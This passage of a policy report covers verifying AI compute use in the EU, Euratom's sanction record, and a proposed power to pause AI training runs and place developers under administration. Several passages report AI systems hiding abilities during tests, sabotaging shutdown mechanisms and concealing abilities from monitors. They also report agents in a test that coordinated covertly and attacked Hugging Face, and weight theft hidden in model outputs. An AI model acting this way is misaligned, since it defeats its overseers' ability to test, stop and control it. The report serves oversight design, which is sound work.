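| Power, cooling and network measurements | Total load and the largest possible job | Usable now, but weak on the type of work |
| Logs and a chip-hour balance | Whether declared jobs account for the available time | Usable once the rules prescribe a common format |
| Repeating samples of output | Whether the declared model produced the output | Worked on open models in 2025 |
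| Repeating samples of training | Whether the declared run produced the checkpoint | Shown on small models |
| Signed statements from chips | Which software a chip started with | On sale, but not secure against the machine's owner |
| Attached monitoring devices | An independent record of activity | Mostly at the design stage in 2025 |

The treaty text should not name any of these methods. It could require operators to keep standard logs from the start and to accept further equipment once the Commission has tested it, with the details in a regulation. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty similarly defines "chip-use verification" broadly, as any method that helps to distinguish permitted from prohibited activity, and leaves the technical protocols to its agency. It would also require developers to report medium-sized training runs before they start, with all the training code and an estimate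 of the number of operations. Inspectors would then have a specific report to check, whichever method they used.

### How many inspectors the EU would need

Nuclear inspectorates provide some benchmarks for the amount of inspection. The IAEA spent more than 14,600 days in the field in 2021 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*. That is about 11 days per location. Britain, which left Euratom on 31 January 2020, now has its own, much smaller system. The *Safeguards annual report 2022* from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, records 39 on-site inspections.

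French nuclear inspectors do much of their work at a desk. In 2024 ASN, then France's nuclear safety authority, carried out 1,813 inspections that took 4,116 person-days. It had about 335 inspectors, so each spent an average of about 12 days a year on inspections. Many of these inspections consisted mainly of examining files. ASN's inspections covered safety and radiation protection, which involve more such paperwork than counting nuclear materials does.

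The number of AI sites is harder to estimate. If the world has about 3,000 data centres above 1 megawatt, which is near the low end of estimates, and 5% of them are in the EU, about 150 would need full accounts. The estimate below assumes that 20 of these are large training sites. That is more than Europe needs today, but it allows for the planned gigafactories and private projects.

| Type of visit | Visits a year | Inspectors × days per visit | Person-days |
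|---|---|---|---|
| Large training sites, monthly | 240 | 4 × 3 | 2,880 |
| The other 130 sites, twice a year | 260 | 3 × 2 | 1,560 |
| Extra visits without notice | 80 | 3 × 2 | 480 |
| Sample of small clusters | 100 | 2 × 1 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | | 5,120 |

An ordinary site would receive 12 person-days of inspection a year, close to the IAEA's average. The EU would need about 100 inspectors if each spent 50 days a year in the field. It would also need perhaps 40 engineers for workload verification (two for each large site), 25 people to run the register and accounts, and 35 for security, legal work and management. The total of 200 is more than five times the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 people when enforcement began.

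Staff would cost €38 million a year, assuming €190,000 for each post. A cluster of 1,000 H100s for repeating training would add about $31 million at 2025 prices, excluding electricity and buildings. Both sums are small compared with the €10 billion of public money on offer for the gigafactories.

The result depends most on the number of large sites and the time inspectors spend in the field. With five large sites instead of 20, the inspectorate would need about 60 inspectors. If its inspectors spent only 12 days in the field, the French average, it would need more than 400. Good monitoring equipment could reduce the need for monthly visits, but somebody would have to analyse the data. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, because AI developers want to hire the engineers who could do this work.

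### Trade secrets, customer data and model weights

West German officials feared in 1957 that Euratom would let France see their industrial technology. Today's rules address this concern mainly by requiring inspectors to protect what they learn. The Commission's security rules apply to that information, and EU officials must keep professional secrets even after they leave their posts. The preamble to the 2025 regulation adds that the Commission should "make every effort" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, according to the Council of the European Union.

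Secrecy has also reduced public scrutiny of the system. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) gives the sensitivity of safeguards information among its reasons for holding no public consultation and making no impact assessment. The Commission had heard from 85 operators and 23 national authorities for an earlier evaluation. So little public scrutiny may be acceptable for a small specialist industry, but AI affects far more people, and an AI inspectorate should at least publish totals for its visits and findings.

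A promise of secrecy is enough for many business records but too weak for model weights. Someone who copies the weights has the finished product, unlike a thief of a fuel factory's designs, who still needs a factory. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a system that stores them. Every inspector with access to the weights is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit or deceive.

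Inspectors should therefore learn as much as possible without receiving the weights. The fingerprints used in training checks make this easier. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it cannot be used to reconstruct the file. An inspector can compare the fingerprints of two models to check whether they are the same, without seeing either model.

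Another solution comes from arms control. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that could measure a nuclear weapon component behind a barrier and show only a green or red light. Inspectors would learn whether the component met the agreed description, but nothing about its design. A sealed computer at the developer's site could do the same for AI by repeating part of a training run and reporting only whether the results matched.

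Both parties would have to trust that computer. The developer would worry that it might send the weights elsewhere, and the inspectors would worry that the developer had tampered with it. Together they could pick it at random from several identical machines, inspect it with outside experts, and keep it on site with no outside connection. Its storage should never leave the building intact.

Sampled checks may even improve security. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who steals a model's weights by hiding pieces of them in its ordinary answers. They found that comparing the model's answers with recomputed ones could slow this theft more than 200-fold, so a developer might want such checks for its own protection.

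Under existing EU rules, evaluators working for the AI Office can require a developer to switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing, so that the company cannot prepare its model for the questions. The draft treaty would instead require logs of its agency's access to training data, along with protection against copying. A European treaty could do both if an independent body logged who gained access and how much data left the system, and kept the evaluators' questions from the developer.

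Customer data need separate treatment because a commercial data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. Inspectors usually need to know only who rented which chips and for how long. If a job looks suspicious, they should first ask the customer to explain it, and a judge should approve any search of the job's contents. The draft treaty would also have governments keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers as far as possible, so that inspectors could access less of outsiders' data.

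The draft would create a larger risk by letting its agency demand checkpoints saved during training, as well as the finished model. An agency that collected these from every developer would hold the most valuable set of AI models in the world, and a single break-in could expose them all. A European inspectorate should leave each checkpoint with the developer that made it, under a seal that neither the developer nor the inspectors can open alone.

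## How Euratom's sanctions have been used since 1958

When inspectors find that a nuclear operator has broken Euratom's safeguards rules, the Commission decides whether to punish it. The Commission is known to have punished operators nine times since 1958. Eight operators received warnings, and the fuel factory at Lingen, in north-west Germany, spent four months under administrators in 1990. Most of the cases are about poor bookkeeping, but they show how the Commission chooses a sanction and what happens when an operator appeals.

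### The four sanctions and the right of appeal

Under Article 83, the Commission can, in increasing order of severity, warn an operator, withdraw special benefits such as financial assistance, place the operator under administration, or withdraw its nuclear materials. It can start with any of these sanctions and chooses according to the seriousness of the breach. It looks first at the rules and materials involved, then at the operator's conduct, including whether anyone acted deliberately. The operator can respond to the Commission's objections before the Commission decides.

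Article 83 covers only the safeguards chapter. If a company breaks another part of the treaty, the Commission has to ask the state to punish it under national law. If the state does nothing, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to rule that the company broke the treaty, under Article 145 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*.

Under Article 157 of the treaty, a decision normally stays in force during an appeal. An appeal against a sanction under Article 83, however, suspends it unless the Court orders immediate enforcement at the request of the Commission or a member state concerned.

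Article 144 also gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over these sanctions. In an ordinary challenge, EU judges can only uphold a decision or annul it. Unlimited jurisdiction allows them to reassess the case and replace the Commission's sanction with a different one.

These rules protect companies well, and with good reason, because no court can undo the months a company has spent under someone else's control. But they are poorly suited to a sanction that lasts at most four months. Even a quick court case can use up much of that time, and Article 83 does not specify whether the four months stop running during the suspension.

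### The nine known decisions

Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists eight sanctions between 1990 and 2006. It omits a ninth, the warning that the European Commission gave a Portuguese research centre in *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021*.

| Year | Operator | Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels, Lingen (Germany) | Undeclared export of enriched uranium | Administration for four months |
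| 1992 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Dounreay | Unrecorded transfers and poor measurements | Warning |
| 1994 | Engineering school, Technical University of Madrid (Spain) | Undeclared installation | Warning |
| 1994 | ATUE, Cadarache (France) | Decision not public | Warning |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten, Hemel Hempstead (UK) | No proper accounts for depleted uranium | Warning |
| 1997 | Enusa, Juzbado (Spain) | Undeclared export of enriched uranium | Warning |
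| 2005 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Harwell | Decision not public | Warning |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group, Sellafield (UK) | Inadequate accounting and reporting | Warning, repealed in 2009 |
| 2021 | National Nuclear Research Centre (Portugal) | Late declaration and unreliable accounts | Warning |

The list is probably complete for the 1990s. The Commission numbered its cases in that decade, and the published decisions are numbers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The unpublished warning to Cadarache fits the gap at number 3. The numbering also suggests that Lingen was the first formal case. Consistent with the list, British minister Tim Eggar told Parliament in 1995 that the UK Atomic Energy Authority had received only one sanction, at Dounreay (Hansard). Later decisions are not numbered, so the Commission may have issued other warnings since 1997 without publishing them.

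The Commission found no diversion of nuclear material in any of the seven published cases. It has apparently never withdrawn an operator's benefits or materials. In three decisions it noted that the operator received no special benefits that could be withdrawn. The Commission then had to choose between a warning, which does an operator little harm, and administration or the withdrawal of its materials.

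### How three boxes of uranium left Lingen

Advanced Nuclear Fuels made reactor fuel at Lingen with about 200 employees. Its parent company in Richland, Washington, supplied it with uranium, and the factory sent the empty containers back. On 8 May 1990, workers moved a pallet with two containers to the plant's entry lock to take out one box of uranium pellets. Somebody then left the pallet outside by mistake, near the store for empty containers, with three boxes of uranium still on it.

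Three days later, another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for shipment to Richland. The employee saw that the containers on the pallet had labels for radioactive material, assumed from their location that they were empty, and replaced the labels with ones marked "empty". An ordinary goods lorry took them to Luxembourg airport and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle. Staff at Richland discovered the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The seals were intact, so nobody could have removed anything.

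The company informed the Commission the next day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 1990 | The company notifies the Commission. |
| 29 May | Officials from the state of Lower Saxony visit the plant and order tighter security. |
| 13 July | The Commission holds a hearing in Brussels. |
| 1 August | The Commission orders four months' administration. |
| 15 August | The German government agrees to the administrators by letter. |
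| 21 August | The administrators start work. |
| 6 October | The company appeals, which suspends the sanction. |
| 7 December | The Court orders immediate enforcement. |
| 21 December | The administration ends. |
| 21 January 1993 | The Court gives judgment. |

The European Commission ruled out a warning, even though it accepted that the company had been negligent and had not tried to divert uranium. The company had exported nuclear material without notice and failed to record the export. The Commission attributed this to a series of mistakes by staff and the organisation, with no back-up checks to catch them. The factory also planned to keep shipping containers regularly. The company had promised new internal rules, but the Commission wanted its own people to make sure they worked.

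The Commission's other reason was that the quantity of uranium was significant and the material was easy to enrich further. This reason is weaker, because the three boxes held less than a fifth of an effective kilogram by Euratom's own measure.

### What the administrators could do

The Commission and the German government chose three administrators. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) names them as Etienne Van der Stricht, who was in charge, and his deputies, Pierre Bodry and Albano Moncada. Van der Stricht was a Commission official, so the regulator supplied at least the head of the board from its own staff. The German government gave its agreement on the last day the Commission had allowed for the appointment.

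The administrators could enter every office, read every document, bring in outside help and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff, but their task was confined to safeguards. They were to check the company's internal rules on nuclear materials, amend them if necessary and supervise how staff applied them. The ordinary managers kept control of production, sales and finance, and the company remained legally responsible for what it did. This was much less than a takeover of the business, although Article 83 itself does not limit administration to safeguards.

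The administrators had to give the Commission an assessment report within eight days of finishing, which meant by 29 December 1990. No published copy appears to exist, so there is no public account of what the administrators changed, whether anyone at the factory resisted their instructions, or whether four months was long enough.

### The appeal and the Court's two rulings

The company asked the Court to annul both the sanction and the appointment. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), it argued that it had already solved the problem. It had obeyed Lower Saxony's order, decided to mark emptied boxes, and introduced a radiation check for every load of empty containers. A computerised monitoring system was due to be running by October. The company said the Commission could have sent inspectors if it wanted to check all this.

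The Commission replied that the administrators needed to help set up the computer system, and that the system's results would be decisive for their report. The Commission had first asked for immediate enforcement in its defence of 7 November, a month after the appeal, and applied for it separately on 15 November. The Court granted the application three weeks later.

As a result, the sanction was legally suspended for 62 of its 122 days. The Court ordered enforcement only until the original four months expired, so the Commission could not add the lost days at the end. If the company had sent the administrators away when it appealed, the administrators would have had the first 46 days and the last 14, in December.

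The company does not seem to have done this. It told the Court that it did not oppose the "continuation" of the administration, which implies that the administrators were still at work. It may have cared more about clearing its name than about removing the administrators.

The judges relied heavily on this consent. They acknowledged that the factory had received more than 350 deliveries since 1979 without a similar mistake. But they pointed out that it had learned of the missing uranium only from outsiders and accepted that it needed better controls. Because the factory also did not object to the administrators, they thought it appropriate to enforce the sanction. The order is therefore a poor guide to how the Court would treat a company that fought to keep administrators out.

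The main case continued for another two years. According to the headings of the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993), the two central arguments were that the Commission could impose a sanction only for an infringement that still existed, and that the sanction was disproportionate. Neither argument overturned the sanction.

Mildenstein cites the judgment as authority for the Commission's power to act against past infringements as well as continuing ones. The Lingen export was over within days, and the company had changed its procedures before the Commission reached its decision. If Article 83 covered only continuing breaches, an operator could escape punishment by correcting each mistake quickly, however many it made.

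The proportionality argument was stronger on the facts, because the company had reported itself within a day and its earlier record was good. But the Commission had limited the administrators to safeguards, which made the sanction much lighter than the treaty allowed. The administration had ended 25 months before the judgment, so a win would have cleared the company's record but could not have undone the administrators' instructions.

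### Warnings with conditions

The Commission next sanctioned Dounreay in Scotland, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority recovered uranium from scrap. Inspectors had complained about unrecorded transfers since March 1991. In November, a physical count showed a large gap between the uranium on site and the uranium in the records. The operator closed the plant within days and started an inquiry. After it washed out the equipment and counted again, the gap was small enough for measurement error to explain.

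The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) imposed a warning mainly because the plant was closed and the failures could not recur while it was shut. The operator had to report on its corrections at least two weeks before restarting, and again within a month afterwards. The Commission said it would consider a further sanction if the problems continued. Eggar told Parliament in 1995 that the operator had since modified the plant and improved its management and accounts.

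In the odder Madrid case, the Commission warned the engineering school even though it had declared its installation to its own government. The school had about 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium in fuel rods, which it had once used for teaching. Spain's authorities had licensed the installation but left it off the list they gave the Commission when Spain joined in 1986, and the Commission learned of it only in June 1994. By the time of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 December 1994* (1994), the school had exported all the uranium and equipment, so administrators would have had nothing to supervise.

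Jenson Tungsten, a small engineering firm, had inherited several tonnes of depleted uranium scrap from earlier occupants of its site. In 1992 inspectors told the firm that it had no proper accounts of the material. It then shipped away 6.4 tonnes without reporting the transfer. Three years after the first inspection it still had no adequate records, and nearly 1.5 tonnes remained unexplained. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 November 1996* (1996) describes this as conduct that would "normally lead" to administration. But the material had little strategic value and the firm no longer did any nuclear work, so the Commission issued a warning, more than four and a half years after inspectors first found the problem.

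All three decisions follow the idea that administration is for correcting a plant that is still operating. The Juzbado case does not fit this idea. Enusa, a Spanish company, made reactor fuel at Juzbado and, in February 1997, sent uranium to the United States among containers that should have been empty, almost exactly as Lingen had done.

| | Lingen, 1990 | Juzbado, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Material sent by mistake | 147 kg of uranium oxide | 82.5 kg of uranium |
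| Strategic value | About 0.17 effective kilograms | About 0.11 effective kilograms |
| Time until discovery | 4 days | 30 days |
| Who discovered it | The American recipient | The American recipient |
| Time from notification to sanction | 11 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Sanction | Administration | Warning |

In its *Commission Decision of 12 December 1997* (1997), the European Commission attributed the mistake to individual employees who had not followed the company's procedures. It also praised the operator's attitude and its good record since 1986. At Lingen, by contrast, the procedures themselves lacked back-up checks.

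But Enusa's failure was arguably worse than Lingen's. Before the shipment left, an internal check had found six drums missing from their usual area. The employee in charge deleted them from the inventory and told nobody, even though material accounts exist to reveal such gaps.

The conditions attached to the warning may explain the Commission's choice better. Enusa had three months to report on staff training, access to the computerised accounts and several other subjects, and it had to give inspectors access to all documents, offices and staff, in addition to their treaty rights. The Commission thus obtained much of what it had wanted at Lingen, except the power to give orders. A warning also does not need a government's agreement. Article 83 mentions no such conditions, but the Commission has attached similar ones to most of its published warnings.

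### Sellafield

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, reprocessed spent reactor fuel and stored plutonium. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* found the site's accounting and reporting procedures inadequate, but did not find that any material was lost or diverted. It required the operator to prove by one deadline that it had introduced remedies, and by a later one that they had worked.

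The operator appealed on 27 April 2006. The appeal suspended the warning, which had been in effect for 69 days. The two sides agreed to pause the court case and look for a solution together, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the Polish edition of its summary of the outcome. They met regularly, agreed on a programme of specific improvements, and reviewed the operator's progress. The Commission repealed the warning on 3 August 2009, after its staff had checked the results on site.

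This was a success if the aim was better accounts. The operator made the changes that the Commission considered necessary and continued its own improvement programme afterwards. But this took more than three years of negotiation, during which the Commission's formal decision had no legal force. The Commission does not mention asking the Court for immediate enforcement, as it had done at Lingen. The operator could bargain even over a warning, because appealing had little downside and removed the deadlines.

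The contrast with Lingen is awkward for the Commission because Sellafield got the lighter sanction, even though one kilogram of plutonium counts for more than five times as much as everything in the three Lingen boxes. The Commission could answer that Lingen had lost track of material, while Sellafield had inadequate procedures. Administration would also have been much harder at Sellafield. Three people could hardly have reorganised the accounts of such a large and complex site in four months, and the British government, which owned the operator through British Nuclear Fuels, would have had to agree to their appointment.

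### Good compliance or reluctance to act

One explanation for so few sanctions is that operators mostly obey the rules. The Commission stated that its 1988 inspections had produced no evidence of diversion (Hansard). The operators at Lingen and Juzbado each reported their mistake within a day of learning about it, and Dounreay closed its own plant. Operators also need a national licence, which gives them a reason to correct problems early.

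Deterrence may contribute to this, but the evidence is thin. Jenson Tungsten neglected its accounts for years after the Lingen case, although as a small firm outside the nuclear industry it may never have heard of the case. Enusa ran a fuel factory much like the one at Lingen, yet it repeated Lingen's mistake seven years later. The lack of evidence of diversion is also only limited reassurance, because Euratom does not routinely look for undeclared activity, and the Madrid installation was missing from its records for more than eight years.

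Good compliance cannot explain why the Commission chose such mild sanctions when it did find serious breaches. Reluctance is a better explanation at Juzbado and probably at Sellafield. One cause could be that the Commission needed a government's agreement to appoint administrators. Seven of the eight warnings went to public bodies or state-owned companies, so governments would have had to agree to administrators over their own organisations. The one operator the Commission placed under administration was private. This pattern is only suggestive, because the state owned much of Europe's nuclear industry in those years.

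The Commission's experience at Lingen may be another cause. It had to obtain Germany's agreement, ask the Court to lift the suspension, and defend a four-month measure in litigation that lasted until 1993, even though the company cooperated. A warning with conditions must have looked like an easier way to get the same improvements.

The record before 1990 is harder to interpret. Inspectors must have found some faulty accounts in those 32 years, and the Commission presumably dealt with them by letter, as it did with Jenson Tungsten before 1996. The Commission does not appear to have published the number of breaches it handled this way, which would show how often it decided against a sanction.

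## Designing a power to place an AI developer under administration

By the time administrators reached the Lingen fuel factory in August 1990, the missing uranium had turned up intact and the company had tightened its procedures. Administrators sent to an AI developer, by contrast, might find a training run in progress and a model that somebody could copy within half an hour. Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty would give them little guidance, because it specifies only who appoints administrators and how long they may stay.

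AI law does not fill the gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and other documents on AI governance and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

### How fast the power would have to work

At Lingen, 97 days passed between the company's notice and the administrators' first day. The Commission took 58 days to reach the hearing and another 19 to decide. Agreeing on the administrators with Germany and installing them took the remaining 20 days.

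Suppose a developer is training a model on 20,000 H100-class chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 40% of its top speed. The cluster's total speed is:

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second

The run would perform about 6.9 × 10^23 operations a day and pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 14.5 days. After 97 days it would have reached about 6.7 × 10^25. Even the last 20 days of the Lingen procedure would be long enough for an entire run of 10^25 operations.

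Larger clusters leave less time to halt them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000. The table shows how many operations two clusters could perform before a halt, with the share of 10^25 operations in brackets.

| Time from warning to halt | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
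|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.7 × 10^23 (2%) | 8.6 × 10^23 (9%) |
| 24 hours | 6.9 × 10^23 (7%) | 3.5 × 10^24 (35%) |
| 3 days | 2.1 × 10^24 (21%) | 1.0 × 10^25 (104%) |
| 97 days | 6.7 × 10^25 (670%) | 3.4 × 10^26 (3,350%) |

In the three days that the President of the Court has to rule on a contested inspection, 100,000 chips could complete the whole run.

A treaty could aim to keep the delay below a tenth of the time such a run takes. That would allow about 35 hours for the smaller cluster and 7 for the larger one, so a single deadline of 6 hours would cover both. The fraction is a judgement, and 10^25 operations does not measure danger, but any reasonable choice gives a deadline in hours.

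The Commission could hardly install a team of administrators in six hours, but it would not need to if the run were paused, because a paused run stops accumulating operations. The treaty should therefore let the Commission first order the developer and the data-centre operator to pause the run. The Commission would then install administrators within a day if the situation still required them.

A recent American case suggests that six hours is realistic for a company that obeys. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Within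 hours Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. However, it was switching off a service, which is easier than safely pausing a training run.

Model weights need even faster protection. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in 27 minutes. A 90-minute warning would leave time to copy it three times. The data-centre operator should therefore block large outgoing transfers just before the developer learns of the order.

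### What should trigger it

Article 83 applies only when an operator has broken a safeguards rule. Officials must therefore rely on facts that a court can check, and companies know in advance what to avoid. But a breach is not a reliable sign of danger. A developer could file every declaration on time while its model learned to evade monitoring, and another could miscount its chips without endangering anyone. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop a system. This would help because losing that capacity would itself be a breach.

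A refused inspection is easier to prove than most breaches because the inspectors witness it. It is also a good reason for suspicion, although a company might refuse in good faith because it disputes whether the treaty covers the site or wants to protect correspondence with its lawyers. A refusal should lead to an immediate pause, and administration should follow only if the company defies a judge's order or starts destroying records.

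Imminent danger is the most important trigger for AI and the hardest to define. In June the US government relied on a demonstrated bypass of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The model itself can also distort the evidence. In experiments, researchers have trained models to hide an ability during tests.

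American proposals offer possible thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after an AI system's unintended conduct had killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. A draft by Anthropic would set higher thresholds, letting the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

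Casualty figures are poor triggers for a model in training, because it has no users yet and any estimate of the harm would be a guess. The House bill also has more suitable triggers, such as sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction or a model's concealment of its abilities from a monitor. Inspectors could observe either before anyone was hurt.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Copying that exclusion in Europe would be a mistake, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI needed four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, so a regulator that waited for the developer to report the danger could lose most of a week.

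Any of these triggers could justify a pause, but administration should also require evidence that the managers cannot or will not carry out the pause properly. This condition would protect a well-run company that reports a dangerous model and stops it. Euratom has no such protection, and the Commission sent administrators to Lingen even though the company had cooperated.

### Who appoints the administrators

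Euratom's rule of joint appointment lets a government block administration by rejecting every candidate.

There are decent reasons to give the state this role. Article 83 makes it responsible for enforcing sanctions, so its police may have to get the administrators into the building. Its hospitals and ministries may also depend on the developer's models. But its government may want to protect the developer, and at Lingen even a cooperative government used all the time it had.

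The Commission could appoint the administrators by itself. This would be fastest, but it would let one institution accuse a company and then run it. A judge would be more impartial, but few judges know who can safely operate a training cluster.

The best compromise is probably for the Commission and each state to agree every year on a list of candidates for administrator. In an emergency, the Commission would choose from the list, and the state would have 12 hours to object on narrow grounds such as a conflict of interest. The run would stay paused while the President of the Court settled any objection. The state would still influence who takes charge but could not block the measure.

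A list would also make the Commission look for qualified people before it needed them. The three administrators at Lingen had to understand nuclear accounts. A team at an AI developer would need engineers who can run a large cluster, security specialists, a lawyer and someone to deal with customers. Most people with the technical skills work for the developer or its competitors, and a competitor's employees should not see the developer's secrets. The inspectorate's own engineers are the obvious core of the team, because they would already know the large sites.

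The appointment must also be hard to forge. Perez mentions an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Someone who could impersonate an EU administrator could steal a frontier model or disable a competitor. The treaty should require a signed electronic order that the developer can verify through a separate channel.

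### Safety duties or the whole business

The Lingen administrators could give managers and staff any instruction about safeguards, but no other instructions. A similar limit for AI would restrict the company's freedom no more than necessary. It would also mean that administrators didn't have to decide on prices, sales or negotiations with investors, for which they would have no particular skill.

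Safety is harder to separate from the rest of the business at an AI developer than at a fuel factory, where the administrators could rewrite the rules on containers while production continued. Pausing a training run idles the developer's most expensive equipment and may delay its next product. Managers who kept control of the budget could also obstruct the administrators by dismissing safety engineers, cancelling a cloud contract or moving the work to an affiliate.

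Giving administrators control of the whole business would close these loopholes, but it would be much harder to justify and would leave EU appointees responsible if the company failed. A middle course is to give them full authority over a fixed list of subjects: training and testing, model weights, access credentials, computing capacity, and safety and security staff. Managers would run everything else but would need the administrators' consent to transfer important assets, delete records or dismiss technical employees.

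### How long it should last

Four months could take up two-thirds of a cycle if AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, as estimated earlier, and a developer might never recover its position. Some problems are quick to fix. Anthropic trained a classifier (a filter that detects a certain kind of request) to block the bypass that had worried the government, and full access to Fable returned after 19 days. But a classifier only works around a model's weaknesses, and a model that had learned to deceive its developers might need new training and months of tests.

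An initial limit of 30 days would suit the easier cases, and a judge could extend it to Euratom's maximum of four months. The Commission should set out at the start what the developer must do to regain control. Perez points out that Anthropic's access returned in stages and depended on evidence, and he finds that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this process. A treaty could follow the same pattern, starting with tests on an isolated system, then allowing limited use, and then normal operation.

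### Whether an appeal suspends the measure

If an AI treaty copied Euratom's rule that an appeal suspends a sanction, a developer could appeal immediately and keep training. The rule protects companies from losses that no court can undo, but a training run can resume from its last checkpoint, which limits the permanent damage from a wrongful pause.

Some of the administrators' acts would be irreversible, such as deleting a model or giving its weights to someone else. An appeal should suspend these acts automatically, but a pause or an order to preserve records should stay in force.

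The House bill takes a similar approach to its shutdown orders. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. This protection is too weak for administration, because only the official who gave the order has to review it quickly. A European judge should review every case within three days, whether or not the company appeals.

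These choices lead to the following timetable, counted from the Commission's decision:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The data-centre operator blocks large outgoing transfers, and the developer must preserve all records. |
| 6 hours | The developer pauses the run and confirms that it has done so. |
| 12 hours | The state's time to object to the administrators ends. |
| 24 hours | The administrators start work, if the Commission has appointed any. |
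| 3 days | A judge confirms or ends the measures. |
| 7 days | The developer has a full hearing before the Commission. |
| 30 days | Administration ends unless a judge extends it. |

### The first hours

Administrators would have to do several things almost at once, and the order would depend on the danger. The table covers the case where the developer has not yet paused the run.

| Task | What the administrators do | Did the Lingen administrators face it? |
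|---|---|---|
| Secure weights and credentials | Block transfers and replace passwords and digital keys, including those that AI agents use | No. Nobody can copy uranium. |
| Halt the training run | Save a checkpoint, stop the job and prevent it from restarting | No. Managers kept control of production. |
| Preserve records | Turn off automatic deletion and copy logs, code and messages to sealed storage | Partly. They could read every document, but the company had already admitted the facts. |
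| Keep essential services running | Move critical customers to an earlier model or another supplier | No. A fuel factory has no users who depend on it from one second to the next. |
| Retain key engineers | Guarantee pay, forbid dismissals and protect staff who follow orders | Hardly. The usual managers stayed, and the task was to revise internal rules. |

Hardware faults interrupt large training runs several times a day, so developers use software that restarts the runs automatically. To stop a run, the administrators would have to end the training program and disable this software. They should normally save a checkpoint first, as evidence and so that the developer can resume if the order proves to be wrong.

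If the model can use tools or reach the internet during training, the administrators should cut its access before saving anything. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These tests were artificial and are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, but they are a good reason not to rely on the model's cooperation. A model can act only through ordinary software that carries out its requests, so engineers can stop it by revoking that software's credentials, whatever the model produces. Because the suspect model may not cooperate, the administrators also should not use it to analyse its own logs.

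If the administrators revoked all credentials at once, they might lock out the people who run the cooling system or lose the keys that decrypt the checkpoints. Perez explains that chemical plants have a similar problem, because an abrupt shutdown can release the substances it was supposed to contain. Trained operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. AI developers should prepare such a sequence and rehearse it with inspectors.

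Even if the model in training has no customers, the developer's other models may have millions. If those models are safe, the administrators should leave them alone. If the danger affects them as well, the administrators need a list of users, such as hospitals and power companies, that cannot lose the service without warning. The House bill would have regulators consider requiring developers to be able to move such operations to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version helps only if the developer has kept it ready and it does not have the same fault.

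Keeping the engineers may be the hardest task, because nobody can force them to work. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. EU administrators could face the same threat, with less time to persuade staff to stay and no shares to offer.

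The administrators must also avoid excluding the people they need. The June US order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that controls on model weights could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem. This would be a particular danger in Europe if the treaty admitted only staff with a security clearance from one country.

### Rights, compensation and errors

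Taking control of a company restricts its freedom to conduct a business and its right to property, which are protected by Articles 16 and 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 52 allows restrictions if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. A separate AI treaty should state that the Charter applies. The Commission should have to explain in writing why a milder measure would fail, and do so again whenever it asks to extend its control.

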